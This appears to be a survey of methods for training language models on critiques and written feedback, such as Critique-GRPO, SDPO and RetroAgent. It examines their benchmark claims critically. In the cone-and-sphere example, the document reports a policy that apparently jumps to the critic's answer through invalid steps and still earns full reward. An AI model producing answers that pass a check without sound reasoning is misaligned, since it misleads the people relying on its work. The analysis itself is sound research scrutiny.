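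For the open-weight models of 2026, the evidence is less reliable because it comes from secondary sources, not the developers' technical reports. In a Chinese newspaper commentary titled "Competition in open-source AI is not a zero-sum game", Hu Dingkun (2026) writes that the American company Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small, released in November, on reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He adds that the previous Inkling was trained on synthetic data generated by Kimi K2.5. Hu wants to show how much other countries owe to Chinese models, but an American newsletter, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), similarly gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

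Some developers also use a teacher without collecting its solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) cites Nvidia's report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has "multi-domain on-policy distillation" in its title. On-policy distillation avoids the cost of collecting solutions, but the teacher has to run during training.

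One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders are more interested in fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up and adding examples to a fine-tuning mix is easy. Laboratories also save successful attempts from reinforcement learning and use them to train later models, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. A developer that does this gets its next demonstrations from training it has already paid for, at least for questions its model can sometimes solve.

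## Checking a claim that no expert data is needed

A method can do without expert demonstrations and still depend on an expert in other ways. A stronger model may have selected the questions, explained the right approach or given away the answer, and none of that counts as a demonstration. The evidence is usually in a paper's appendices, among the prompts and training settings. To check a claim, find out:

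1. who or what selected the training questions
2. what the critic reads before it writes
3. how much stronger the critic is than the policy
4. what the critiques tell the policy
5. what training the policy had received beforehand
6. which methods the paper compares against, on what test questions and with what settings

Zhang, Sun and colleagues published the first version of *Critique-GRPO* in 2025, and the final version appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. For each question, the policy writes seven attempts, the critic writes a critique of each, and the policy then writes a new attempt, called a refinement, with the critique in view. The method adds one refinement, preferably a correct one, to the seven attempts and trains the policy on all eight as a GRPO group. No expert writes a solution for the policy to copy.

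### The questions and the critic

Zhang and colleagues drew their 4,000 training questions from the set that Yan and colleagues built for LUFFY, which contains only questions that DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly within 8,192 tokens. Critique-GRPO never shows the policy R1's solutions, but those solutions were used to select the questions. This selection removes many faulty answer keys and unsolvable questions, because every remaining key matches a strong model's answer. A developer starting from raw questions would have to do that filtering themselves.

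The critic's prompt contains the question, the correct answer and the policy's attempt, so the critic never has to solve the question itself. The prompt instructs the critic to explain briefly, step by step, whether the attempt is right and to end with a verdict. It doesn't tell the critic to keep the answer secret. If the verdict differs from the checking program's, the critic has to write a new critique.

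Critique-GRPO needs no stock of expert solutions, but in its main experiments it uses at least seven times as much text from a stronger model as one R1 solution per question would require. The critic is GPT-4o, and the policies have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the paper's algorithm, the critic reads every attempt. With 128 questions per update, seven attempts per question and 400 updates, GPT-4o would write about 358,000 critiques, or 90 for each of the 4,000 questions. At the average length of 683 tokens, that is about 245 million tokens. One R1 solution per question would take at most 33 million.

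GPT-4o may not be essential as the critic. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 over eight benchmarks when it acted as its own critic, still with the answer key, compared with 68.3 when GPT-4o was the critic. But Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively on expert demonstrations, so a model without that training might be a worse critic.

### The cone and the sphere

Zhang and colleagues print one question in full as an example of a successful refinement. It comes from their experiment in which they gave GRPO-trained models, here the policy Qwen3-8B, critiques on questions the models still failed.

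A sphere fits inside a cone, touching its base and its side. The sphere's surface area equals the area of the cone's base. Slicing the cone down the middle gives an isosceles triangle. What is the cosine of the angle at the top?

Let r be the sphere's radius, R the radius of the base, h the cone's height and θ half the angle at the top, so that tan θ = R/h. A correct solution runs as follows:

1. The areas are equal, so 4πr² = πR², which gives R = 2r.
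2. In the slice, the sphere appears as a circle touching all three sides of the triangle. Its radius is the triangle's area divided by half its perimeter, so r = Rh / (R + √(R² + h²)).
3. Substituting R = 2r gives √(4r² + h²) = 2h − 2r.
4. Squaring both sides gives 3h² = 8rh, so h = 8r/3.
5. Then tan θ = 2r ÷ (8r/3) = 3/4.
6. The cosine of the full angle is (1 − tan²θ) / (1 + tan²θ) = (1 − 9/16) / (1 + 9/16) = 7/25.

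The policy's first attempt found R = 2r but replaced step 2 with r/R = (h − r)/h. The denominator on the right should be the length of the cone's sloping side, not its height. This mistake leads to h = 2r, tan θ = 1 and a final answer of 0.

GPT-4o flagged the faulty equation but gave the wrong reason, that the equation ignored the equal areas. It then outlined the correct method, which was to find the circle's radius from the area and half-perimeter, substitute R = 2r, solve for h, relate h to θ and apply the double-angle formula. It ended with the answer, 7/25.

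In the refinement, the policy repeats the faulty equation, reaches tan θ = 1 and an answer of 0 again, and then labels this incorrect. It next uses the right formula from step 2, but with h = 2r carried over from the faulty equation. This gives r = 2(√2 − 1)r, or r = 0.83r, which no sphere can satisfy. The policy continues anyway and derives tan θ = 1 once more. It then writes the formula from step 6 and substitutes 3/4 for tan θ.

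Nothing earlier in the refinement leads to tan θ = 3/4. With tan θ = 1, the formula gives 0. The only positive value of tan θ that gives the critique's answer, 7/25, is 3/4, so the policy may have worked backwards from that answer. It may instead have partly recalled a correct solution, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

A check of the final answer cannot detect any of this. The program finds that 7/25 matches the key and gives a reward of 1. If the policy's seven attempts all failed, every token in the refinement, including the wrong equation and the impossible radius, would get an advantage of 0.875. The correct six-step solution would get the same advantage.

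Training on such a refinement could lead the policy to memorise the answer to this question, because the update leaves out the critique. Critique-GRPO computes the probability of each token in the refinement from only the question and the preceding tokens, so the policy would learn to jump from tan θ = 1 to 7/25 without having seen the answer. The method also uses LUFFY's shaping function, which gives extra weight to unlikely tokens, and an unjustified 3/4 is probably one of them.

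One example doesn't show how common the problem is. Someone could estimate this with little work by reading 100 randomly chosen refinements that earned a reward. If all 100 were sound, the share of faulty ones would probably be below 3%.

### Is it distillation?

Zhang and colleagues reply that they use GPT-4o as a reward model, "not for expert knowledge distillation", and that its critiques contain no expert demonstrations. They are right in the narrow sense that the policy writes every token it trains on and is never trained to imitate GPT-4o's text. But the critique of the cone problem contains the answer as well as a plan, which is the kind of hint that SAGE and HiLL supply.

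The theoretical analysis in the final version helps show how much information a critique can carry. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 20 options at each. A learner told only whether its solution is right or wrong may have to search 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) combinations. If the critic points to the first error each time, the learner needs about 10 × 20 = 200 attempts. If the critic also gives the correct step, it needs about 10. That last reduction comes from the critic's knowledge of the solution, whether or not the method is called distillation.

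Two of the paper's findings are evidence against the idea that the policy mostly copies. First, when shown only the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Base solved 7% of the questions it had kept failing, no more than when it was told only that its attempt was wrong. With full critiques, it solved 55%.

Putting expert solutions into the critiques helped little. Both base and instruction-tuned models tended to respond with a few concluding sentences and the correct answer, leaving out the reasoning. This is evidence that Critique-GRPO's success doesn't come from complete solutions in the critiques. It also shows the danger of giving the policy too much of the solution, because those short responses would still pass the answer check.

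A failed refinement in the appendix gives a little more evidence. The problem is to find the maximum of an expression in three variables, and the correct answer is 10/3. The policy correctly rewrote the problem in terms of two angles, then assumed without justification that the angles were equal, and got 105/32. GPT-4o rejected the correct rewriting and missed the false assumption. Its critique gave the right answer but no method for reaching it, and the policy failed again. GPT-4o misdiagnosed the error in both printed examples, and the policy reached the right answer only in the one where the critique also outlined a method.

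Two examples are too few to show that the outlines cause the improvement. A direct test would be to repeat the training with critiques that describe the errors but leave out the answer and the suggested method.

### How much the stronger critic adds

The final version does include a relevant comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with different kinds of critiques and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The right-hand column shows the average recalculated without AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

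| Critique during training | All eight benchmarks | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.2 | 44.7 |
| "Incorrect" or "correct" only | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| The same, plus the correct answer | 45.3 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o, about 680 tokens | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o, about 2,080 tokens | 46.0 | 50.2 |

The bare verdict needs no stronger model, since a program can produce it from the answer key. It accounts for 3.4 of the 5.9 points that Critique-GRPO gained over GRPO. With AIME excluded, GPT-4o's best critiques scored only 0.6 points higher than the verdict with the answer, and its longer critiques scored no higher. The claim that Critique-GRPO needs no expert is therefore better supported than the main experiments suggest, at least for this model.

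It is less clear that the critiques caused the gain. In the paper's algorithm, the policy writes a refinement of each of its seven attempts, and the method keeps one refinement, preferably a correct one. The policy therefore gets 14 chances to solve each question, while the GRPO baseline gets eight. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time and the critiques don't help, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases, and all 14 fail in 49%. Critique-GRPO also uses the shaping function, and in the first version removing it lowered the average from 48.1 to 44.1. A fairer baseline would give GRPO 14 attempts and apply the same shaping to one correct attempt.

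One control shows that the content of the critiques matters. When the experimenters swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, entropy rose sharply and performance got worse. But this doesn't measure how much the real critiques help, because false information can do harm even where accurate information adds little.

### Checking the comparisons

The final version measures its headline gains, 15.0 to 21.6 points, against the untrained models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, plain GRPO accounts for 9.1 of the 15.0 points. On Qwen3-8B, it accounts for 10.5 of the 15.0, and Critique-GRPO's additions account for the other 4.5.

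Some of the gain on Qwen3-8B may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. The evaluation cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and the untrained model used more than 6,000 on a single trigonometry exercise. Training with Critique-GRPO tended to shorten its answers. Shan Yang compared released models and found that, under tight limits, finishing accounted for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Repeating the test with a limit of 32,000 tokens would show whether the same is true here.

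The averages are noisy because some benchmarks are small. One AIME 2024 question is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 0.4 points on an eight-benchmark average. One AMC question is worth 2.5 points on its benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report three evaluation runs, but they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The runs should therefore be nearly identical, and comparing them reveals little about how much chance affects the scores. Comparing the paper's two versions gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Critique-GRPO's average on Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 48.1 to 47.1 between versions, and GRPO's fell from 41.7 to 41.2.

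Scores copied from other papers need particular care. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final version compares Critique-GRPO with three public models trained by reinforcement learning: SimpleRL-Zero, PRIME-Zero and Oat-Zero. The three models' scores come from Yan and colleagues, who sampled answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6) and averaged 32 attempts per question on AIME and AMC. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.6 on MATH-500 in their evaluation and 51.2 in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation. This 7.6-point gap makes it hard to interpret a lead on that benchmark.

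The copied scores also omit the strongest competitors. In Yan and colleagues' table, LUFFY and their own on-policy run both have higher maths averages than any of the three public models, but the Critique-GRPO comparison includes neither.

### Critique-GRPO against LUFFY

The first version of the paper did test LUFFY, with the same 4,000 questions and an R1 solution for each. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

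| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.8 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 32.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 60.7 |
| LUFFY | 43.5 | 60.9 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer only | 43.5 | 62.9 |
| Critique-GRPO, GPT-4o critiques | 48.1 | 65.9 |

Critique-GRPO led LUFFY by 4.6 and 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning from a model's own refinements works better than imitating an expert. They suggest that refinements are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the policy can already do. The tables in the final published version omit LUFFY.

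The result is useful but inconclusive. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, nearly two-thirds of Critique-GRPO's lead over LUFFY comes from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Critique-GRPO solved six AIME questions and LUFFY solved three. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, LUFFY scored 26.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing and below the untrained model's 31.8. When Zhong and colleagues trained another Qwen model with LUFFY, it scored 1.0 on GPQA, apparently because it failed to give answers in a readable form. The same problem might explain part of the gap here. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead is spread over more benchmarks and is more convincing.

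Long answers may also have handicapped LUFFY. The first version reports that LUFFY's answers exceeded 6,000 tokens, while Critique-GRPO's were much shorter. If that version used the same 8,192-token limit as the final one, more of LUFFY's answers than Critique-GRPO's would have been cut off. This could have affected the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but probably not on Qwen3-8B-Base, where Critique-GRPO's answers were about as long as those of the other reinforcement-learning methods.

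Fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations improved Qwen2.5-7B-Base by only one point, which is suspiciously small given the large gain in Limozin and colleagues' corrected experiment. They used a different model and 45,000 demonstrations, so 4,000 may have been too few. Poor training settings could also explain the small gain.

More importantly, neither version lists fine-tuning followed by GRPO among its baselines. That was the best way of using demonstrations in Limozin and colleagues' experiments, so beating LUFFY is not enough to show that critiques beat demonstrations. A convincing test would give both methods the same questions and the same total compute, including the compute used to generate R1's solutions and GPT-4o's critiques.

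### Test questions the model may already know

A fair comparison can still mislead if the model saw the test questions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this contamination affects Qwen2.5 on widely used benchmarks, and that conclusions drawn from its results on those benchmarks may be unreliable. The paper started from the strange finding that several research teams had improved scores by training with random or even incorrect rewards.

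A random reward is the same on average for right and wrong attempts, so it cannot teach the policy which ones to repeat. If scores rise anyway, training has probably brought out something already in the model, such as a remembered answer or a useful habit. According to the paper, these gains appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and rarely in models such as Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how RLVR can activate memorised shortcuts.

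Critique-GRPO's evaluation includes all three of those benchmarks, and two of its main models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Contamination inflates the scores of both GRPO and Critique-GRPO, so comparing them removes part of the effect. Some may remain, because one method could be better at getting a model to recall memorized answers. Critique-GRPO also beat GRPO by 3 to 5 points on TheoremQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, three science and general-knowledge tests that are not among the benchmarks named above. Memorized maths questions are therefore less likely to explain the whole advantage.

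New questions offer a simple check. AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Yan and colleagues tested models built on it on both years:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 33.4 | 11.9 |
| PRIME-Zero | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| OpenReasoner-Zero | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' on-policy run | 25.1 | 15.3 |
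| Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| LUFFY | 29.4 | 23.1 |

The models in the rows from SimpleRL-Zero to the on-policy run were trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. All of them did worse on the newer questions, and Oat-Zero's score fell by nearly two-thirds. A harder exam could explain some of this, but it should also have lowered the fine-tuned model's score, which did not change. Contamination is a plausible explanation, though R1's solutions may also have taught the fine-tuned model skills that mattered more in 2025. With 30 questions a year, the evidence is only suggestive.

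*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides a cleaner test called RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty, so the model cannot have memorised the answers during training. Arithmetic covers only a small part of mathematical reasoning, so anyone checking a claim should also look for results on recent competitions and on models from another family. A run with random rewards would also help, because it shows how much of a gain appears without useful feedback.

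### What each method uses

The table below applies the first five checks to the main methods. "Expert solutions" includes reference solutions from any source, and the last column also covers the particular models used in the experiments. Critique-GRPO with a bare verdict comes closest to needing no expert data. Its questions still came from a set filtered using R1's solutions, but a developer could filter questions another way.

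| Method | Questions | Answer keys | Expert solutions | Stronger model | Earlier training on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | none | none | not required, but Qwen3-8B had it |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | yes | yes | at least one per fine-tuning question | writes the solutions beforehand | the first stage provides it |
| LUFFY | yes | yes | one per question | writes the solutions beforehand | not required |
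| PrefixRL | yes | yes | one per hard question, which the policy can find itself | not required | the main test model was distilled from another model |
| MENTOR | yes | yes | none | runs throughout training | not required |
| SAGE | yes | yes | one per hard question | not required | tested on instruction-tuned models |
| HATCH | yes | yes | one per hard question | not required | Qwen3-8B had it |
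| Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o | yes | yes, and the critic sees them | none | runs throughout training | not required, but Qwen3-8B had it |
| Critique-GRPO with its own critiques | yes | yes, and the critic sees them | none | none | Qwen3-8B had it |
| Critique-GRPO with a bare verdict | yes | yes | none | none | not required |

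## Other ways to train on written feedback

Critique-GRPO trains the policy on its own attempts, which it rewrote after reading a critique. The policy can also learn to imitate the feedback itself or to write answers that fit a given comment. It can use a copy of itself that has read the feedback to set a target probability for every token. Or it can store lessons and read them before later attempts. Some of these methods need only an error message from a program, while others need a complete expert solution that the policy never sees directly.

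### From critiques to corrected attempts

The earliest methods worked on fixed datasets. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), GPT-4o writes critiques of answers that may contain errors, and the model learns to reproduce the critiques. This beat fine-tuning on correct answers by 4–10% on six maths benchmarks. Because the model copies a stronger model's text, the method depends heavily on the quality of that text. When Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this method with brief comments from GPT-5-nano in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B's average on five maths benchmarks fell from 27.0 to 9.1. A stronger critic may help. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's critiques scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after one round of correction, against 33.3% for a model fine-tuned on its own critiques,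 a difference of two questions.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on refinements, which are answers it rewrote after reading feedback. Fine-tuning makes the better version more likely given only the original question, but the model learns nothing from failed rewrites.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt both ideas to reinforcement learning in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the feedback comes from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The method requires no worked solutions, but a feedback model that strong can suggest a fix as well as point out a mistake.

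Their first method, RLTF-SD, trains on second attempts. The policy answers, reads the feedback and answers again. The update then treats the second answer as a response to the question alone, with the advantage

A = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose all eight first attempts fail and all eight second attempts succeed. Each success would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 if measured against the other second attempts, so the policy would learn nothing from good feedback. Measuring each success against the first attempts instead gives an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1.

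The second method, RLTF-FM, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a loss for predicting the judge's critique, so it brings critique fine-tuning into the training loop. The scores below are percentages for first attempts without feedback. "Two-turn GRPO" rewards both attempts but has no special step for transferring what the policy learned from the feedback.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
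|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on the three puzzles but only 2 to 4 points in maths. Two-turn GRPO clearly beat ordinary GRPO only on Binary Matrix. On the other tasks, seeing the feedback during training improved first attempts little or not at all, much as success with hints can fail to carry over to attempts without them. When Song and colleagues reduced the feedback to "correct" or "incorrect", RLTF-SD did worse. In Critique-GRPO, by contrast, feedback of this kind still produced more than half of the gain over GRPO.

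### A target for every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to judge each token of the original attempt. Their method is called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). The policy writes an attempt y at question q and receives feedback f. The same model then reads f and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of y. It doesn't write a second attempt. The model with the feedback in view is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The loss for one attempt is

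Σₜ KL( π(· | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | q, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here KL(a ‖ b) is Σ a log(a/b) over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making them stop depending on the feedback.

One of their examples asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is to close the bracket after n. With made-up probabilities for the token that follows n:

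| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage: log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 |

The loss at this position is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08, or about 1.15. Where the feedback changes nothing, the two distributions match and the loss is zero. Unlike GRPO, SDPO singles out the faulty token, and it also raises the probability of the closing bracket, which the student never wrote.

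The feedback in these experiments consists of program output, such as a runtime error or a failed test, and a correct attempt from the same group if the policy has produced one, so it requires no expert. Using this feedback adds little time because scoring existing text is much faster than generating it.

On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own correct answers, which is close to Scheurer's method, gave 42.7%. The model apparently trained on the same 131 problems, with half of each problem's tests, and the final grading used all the tests. The scores therefore don't measure how well it would do on new problems.

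Both kinds of feedback contributed. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with the policy's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the accuracy with both to 44.5%, because the teacher then stayed too close to what the student had written.

SDPO also works without program output as long as some attempts succeed. On four science subjects and a tool-use task, it averaged about 70%, against 67% for GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% in chemistry with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions. But in biology, both models that Hübotter and colleagues tested scored about 3 points lower with SDPO than with GRPO.

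SDPO needs a model that can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training can also become unstable because the teacher changes along with the student. When nothing restrained the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 49.3% with a teacher built from a slow-moving average of the student's weights.

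### When the teacher reads a reference solution

Papers use the name SDPO for setups that give the teacher different information. *MulFeRL* (2026) runs SDPO as a baseline with feedback from GPT-4o, while *DemoPSD* (2026) describes it with a verified reasoning trace or the true answer in the teacher's prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) proposes a closely related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which gives the teacher verified reasoning from a dataset. The student still trains on its own text, but OPSD, like LUFFY, needs a worked solution for every question.

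The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) proposes a test for such hidden information. The information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what is available at test time, and riskier the more it presupposes the solution. An error message does fairly well on this test, since a model can trace its own program and notice a division by zero, but a worked solution does badly.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a limit on what the student can learn. Suppose a question has two reference solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry, and the teacher sees one of them at random. The teacher gives the next word "Let" a probability of 100% if it sees the first solution, and "Draw" a probability of 100% if it sees the second. The student can't see which solution the teacher has, so its best prediction is 50% for each word. If the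 loss is KL(teacher ‖ student), it can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The student's entropy is then also 0.69, while the teacher's is zero in both cases. In general, the minimum loss is the mutual information between the hidden text and the teacher's next token, given what the student can see.

Students also imitate the teacher's confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 maths problems, with and without a correct solution in the prompt. Including the solution reduced the average answer length from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer.

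They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the answers written without help left AIME 2024 accuracy roughly unchanged, at 54.8% before and 51.0% after. Training on those written with a solution in view cut it to 20.2%. This second model had learned to go straight to conclusions it could not have reached unaided, and had stopped checking its work.

The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. GRPO raised this model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions in the teacher's prompt lowered it by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the long reasoning was removed from those solutions, leaving only the final write-up. The prompt describes the solution as previously correct, so the model probably wrote it, not an expert. The harm seems to come from giving the teacher the solution, regardless of who wrote it. Kim and colleagues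 suggest that SDPO does well in chemistry because the tasks there are narrow, so the model doesn't need to express doubt.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether the solution in OPSD's prompt helps at all. On questions that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2%. But the teacher could finish a problem without noticing where the student had gone wrong. Across three model sizes, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of partial attempts that contained an error.

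Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt often gave better results. Qwen3 models can reason in a "thinking" block before they answer, or answer directly. When a thinking teacher trained a non-thinking student, the student did better if the teacher saw only the problem, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain in this setting therefore came from the thinking mode. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) similarly found in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* that a solution to a different problem sometimes worked better than the correct solution.

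Reference solutions can still help. With thinking enabled for both teacher and student, standard OPSD lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. These gains are small, so a developer with worked solutions would need a good reason to choose Purified OPSD over fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

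### Feedback as a condition on the answer

Luo and colleagues train without any reward number in the loss. They put the feedback in front of the question and train the policy to write the answer that received it. Bad answers stay in the training data, paired with bad feedback. At test time, the prompt starts with praise, such as a comment that the answer is correct and clear. If π₀ is the starting model and c the feedback, the policy should learn

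π(y | q, c) ∝ π₀(y | q) × p(c | q, y)

where p(c | q, y) is the chance that answer y receives feedback c. Suppose the starting model writes a sound solution 10% of the time, and the reviewer praises 80% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones. Among praised answers, the sound share is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, so a policy prompted with praise should succeed about 47% of the time. The second stage of training has the policy write new answers under praise and collects fresh feedback on them. One more round with the same reviewer would raise the share to 88%.

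GPT-5-nano supplied the feedback and was asked for comments and a score, not solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 28.8 after the first stage and to 38.7 after the second. GRPO reached 38.4 with GPT-5-nano's scores as its reward, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against GRPO with an answer key. The policy learned to respond to the condition, scoring 68.5% on MATH-500 when prompted with praise and 17.1% when prompted with harsh criticism.

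The method's first stage drops every question on which all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. This filtering requires a correctness check, although the paper describes the method as working without verifiers or data filtering. The dropped questions are also ones that GRPO can't learn from.

Feedback about style can also damage training. When the praise mentioned conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise, and kept shortening its answers until training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed this. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model conditioned on feedback may also learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

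### Feedback for agents

An agent takes many actions before it finds out whether it succeeded, so a single reward at the end gives little indication of which action was at fault. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, train one model to act and to describe in words what its actions will lead to. The training target for each description is

description at step t = summary of (what happened next, predicted description from step t + 1)

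They call this a language Bellman backup, after the reinforcement learning equation that computes a state's value from the value of the next state. Suppose a customer-service agent promises a refund and then finds that the order isn't eligible. The description of the eligibility check will mention a broken rule. With more training, the description of the promise, one step earlier, will mention it too.

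The model uses these predictions to write a critique of its action, rewrites the action, and learns to produce the rewritten version without the critique. The feedback comes from the model itself and from what happened in the environment, so it contains no expert solutions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent:

| Method | Hard MATH problems | 20 Questions | Retail customer service | Airline customer service |
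|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Variant of SDPO | 57.1 | 10.4 | 24 | 14 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |

The method did best on tasks with many steps. A maths answer counts as a single action, so there is no future to predict, and the method reduces to rewriting answers. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 72.7 on the maths problems, compared with 71.8 for GRPO and 73.4 for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Results for the SDPO variant are weak evidence about SDPO itself, because the variant's teacher read four other attempts instead of real feedback. Hong and colleagues warn that their method depends on the base model predicting plausible outcomes, which it can fail to do on very complex tasks.

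In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the feedback as text. After each episode, the agent reviews what it did, estimates how much of the task it completed and writes a short lesson. In each later group of attempts, only half of the prompts include lessons from similar tasks.

RetroAgent chooses lessons by a score that combines two parts. One is the similarity between the old task and the new one. The other is

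u + √(ln N / n)

where u is the lesson's recent success rate, n the number of times the agent has used it and N the number of times it has used any lesson. After 100 uses in all, a lesson with a success rate of 0.8 and 50 uses scores 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10. A lesson with a rate of 0.5 and a single use scores 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65, so the agent tries it again before deciding that it is worse.

The agent also receives a reward based on its own estimate of its progress. If its best average success rate on a task so far is 0.25 and it judges that a failed attempt completed 0.6 of the task, that attempt gets the difference, 0.35, as a bonus. Failed attempts can then have different rewards, which GRPO can compare. The environment reports success or failure and the agent writes everything else, so the method needs no expert solutions.

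The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GiGPO refines GRPO by also comparing actions taken from the same situation. In one version of RetroAgent, reinforcement learning also trains the agent to judge correctly whether it succeeded.

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | RetroAgent | RetroAgent with trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
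| Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) | 11.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| MineSweeper | 39.3 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

RetroAgent can also use its stored lessons at test time, which the GRPO model can't, so part of RetroAgent's lead may come from the lessons in the prompt rather than from what the policy learned. Testing it with an empty memory would show how much of the lead remains without them.

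### What happens when every attempt fails

These methods differ most on the questions that GRPO can't learn from. The table shows where the feedback came from in each set of experiments and what the policy can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong.

| Method | Source of feedback | Expert solutions | Signal from an all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique fine-tuning | GPT-4o | none required, but the policy copies GPT-4o's critiques | yes, from the critiques |
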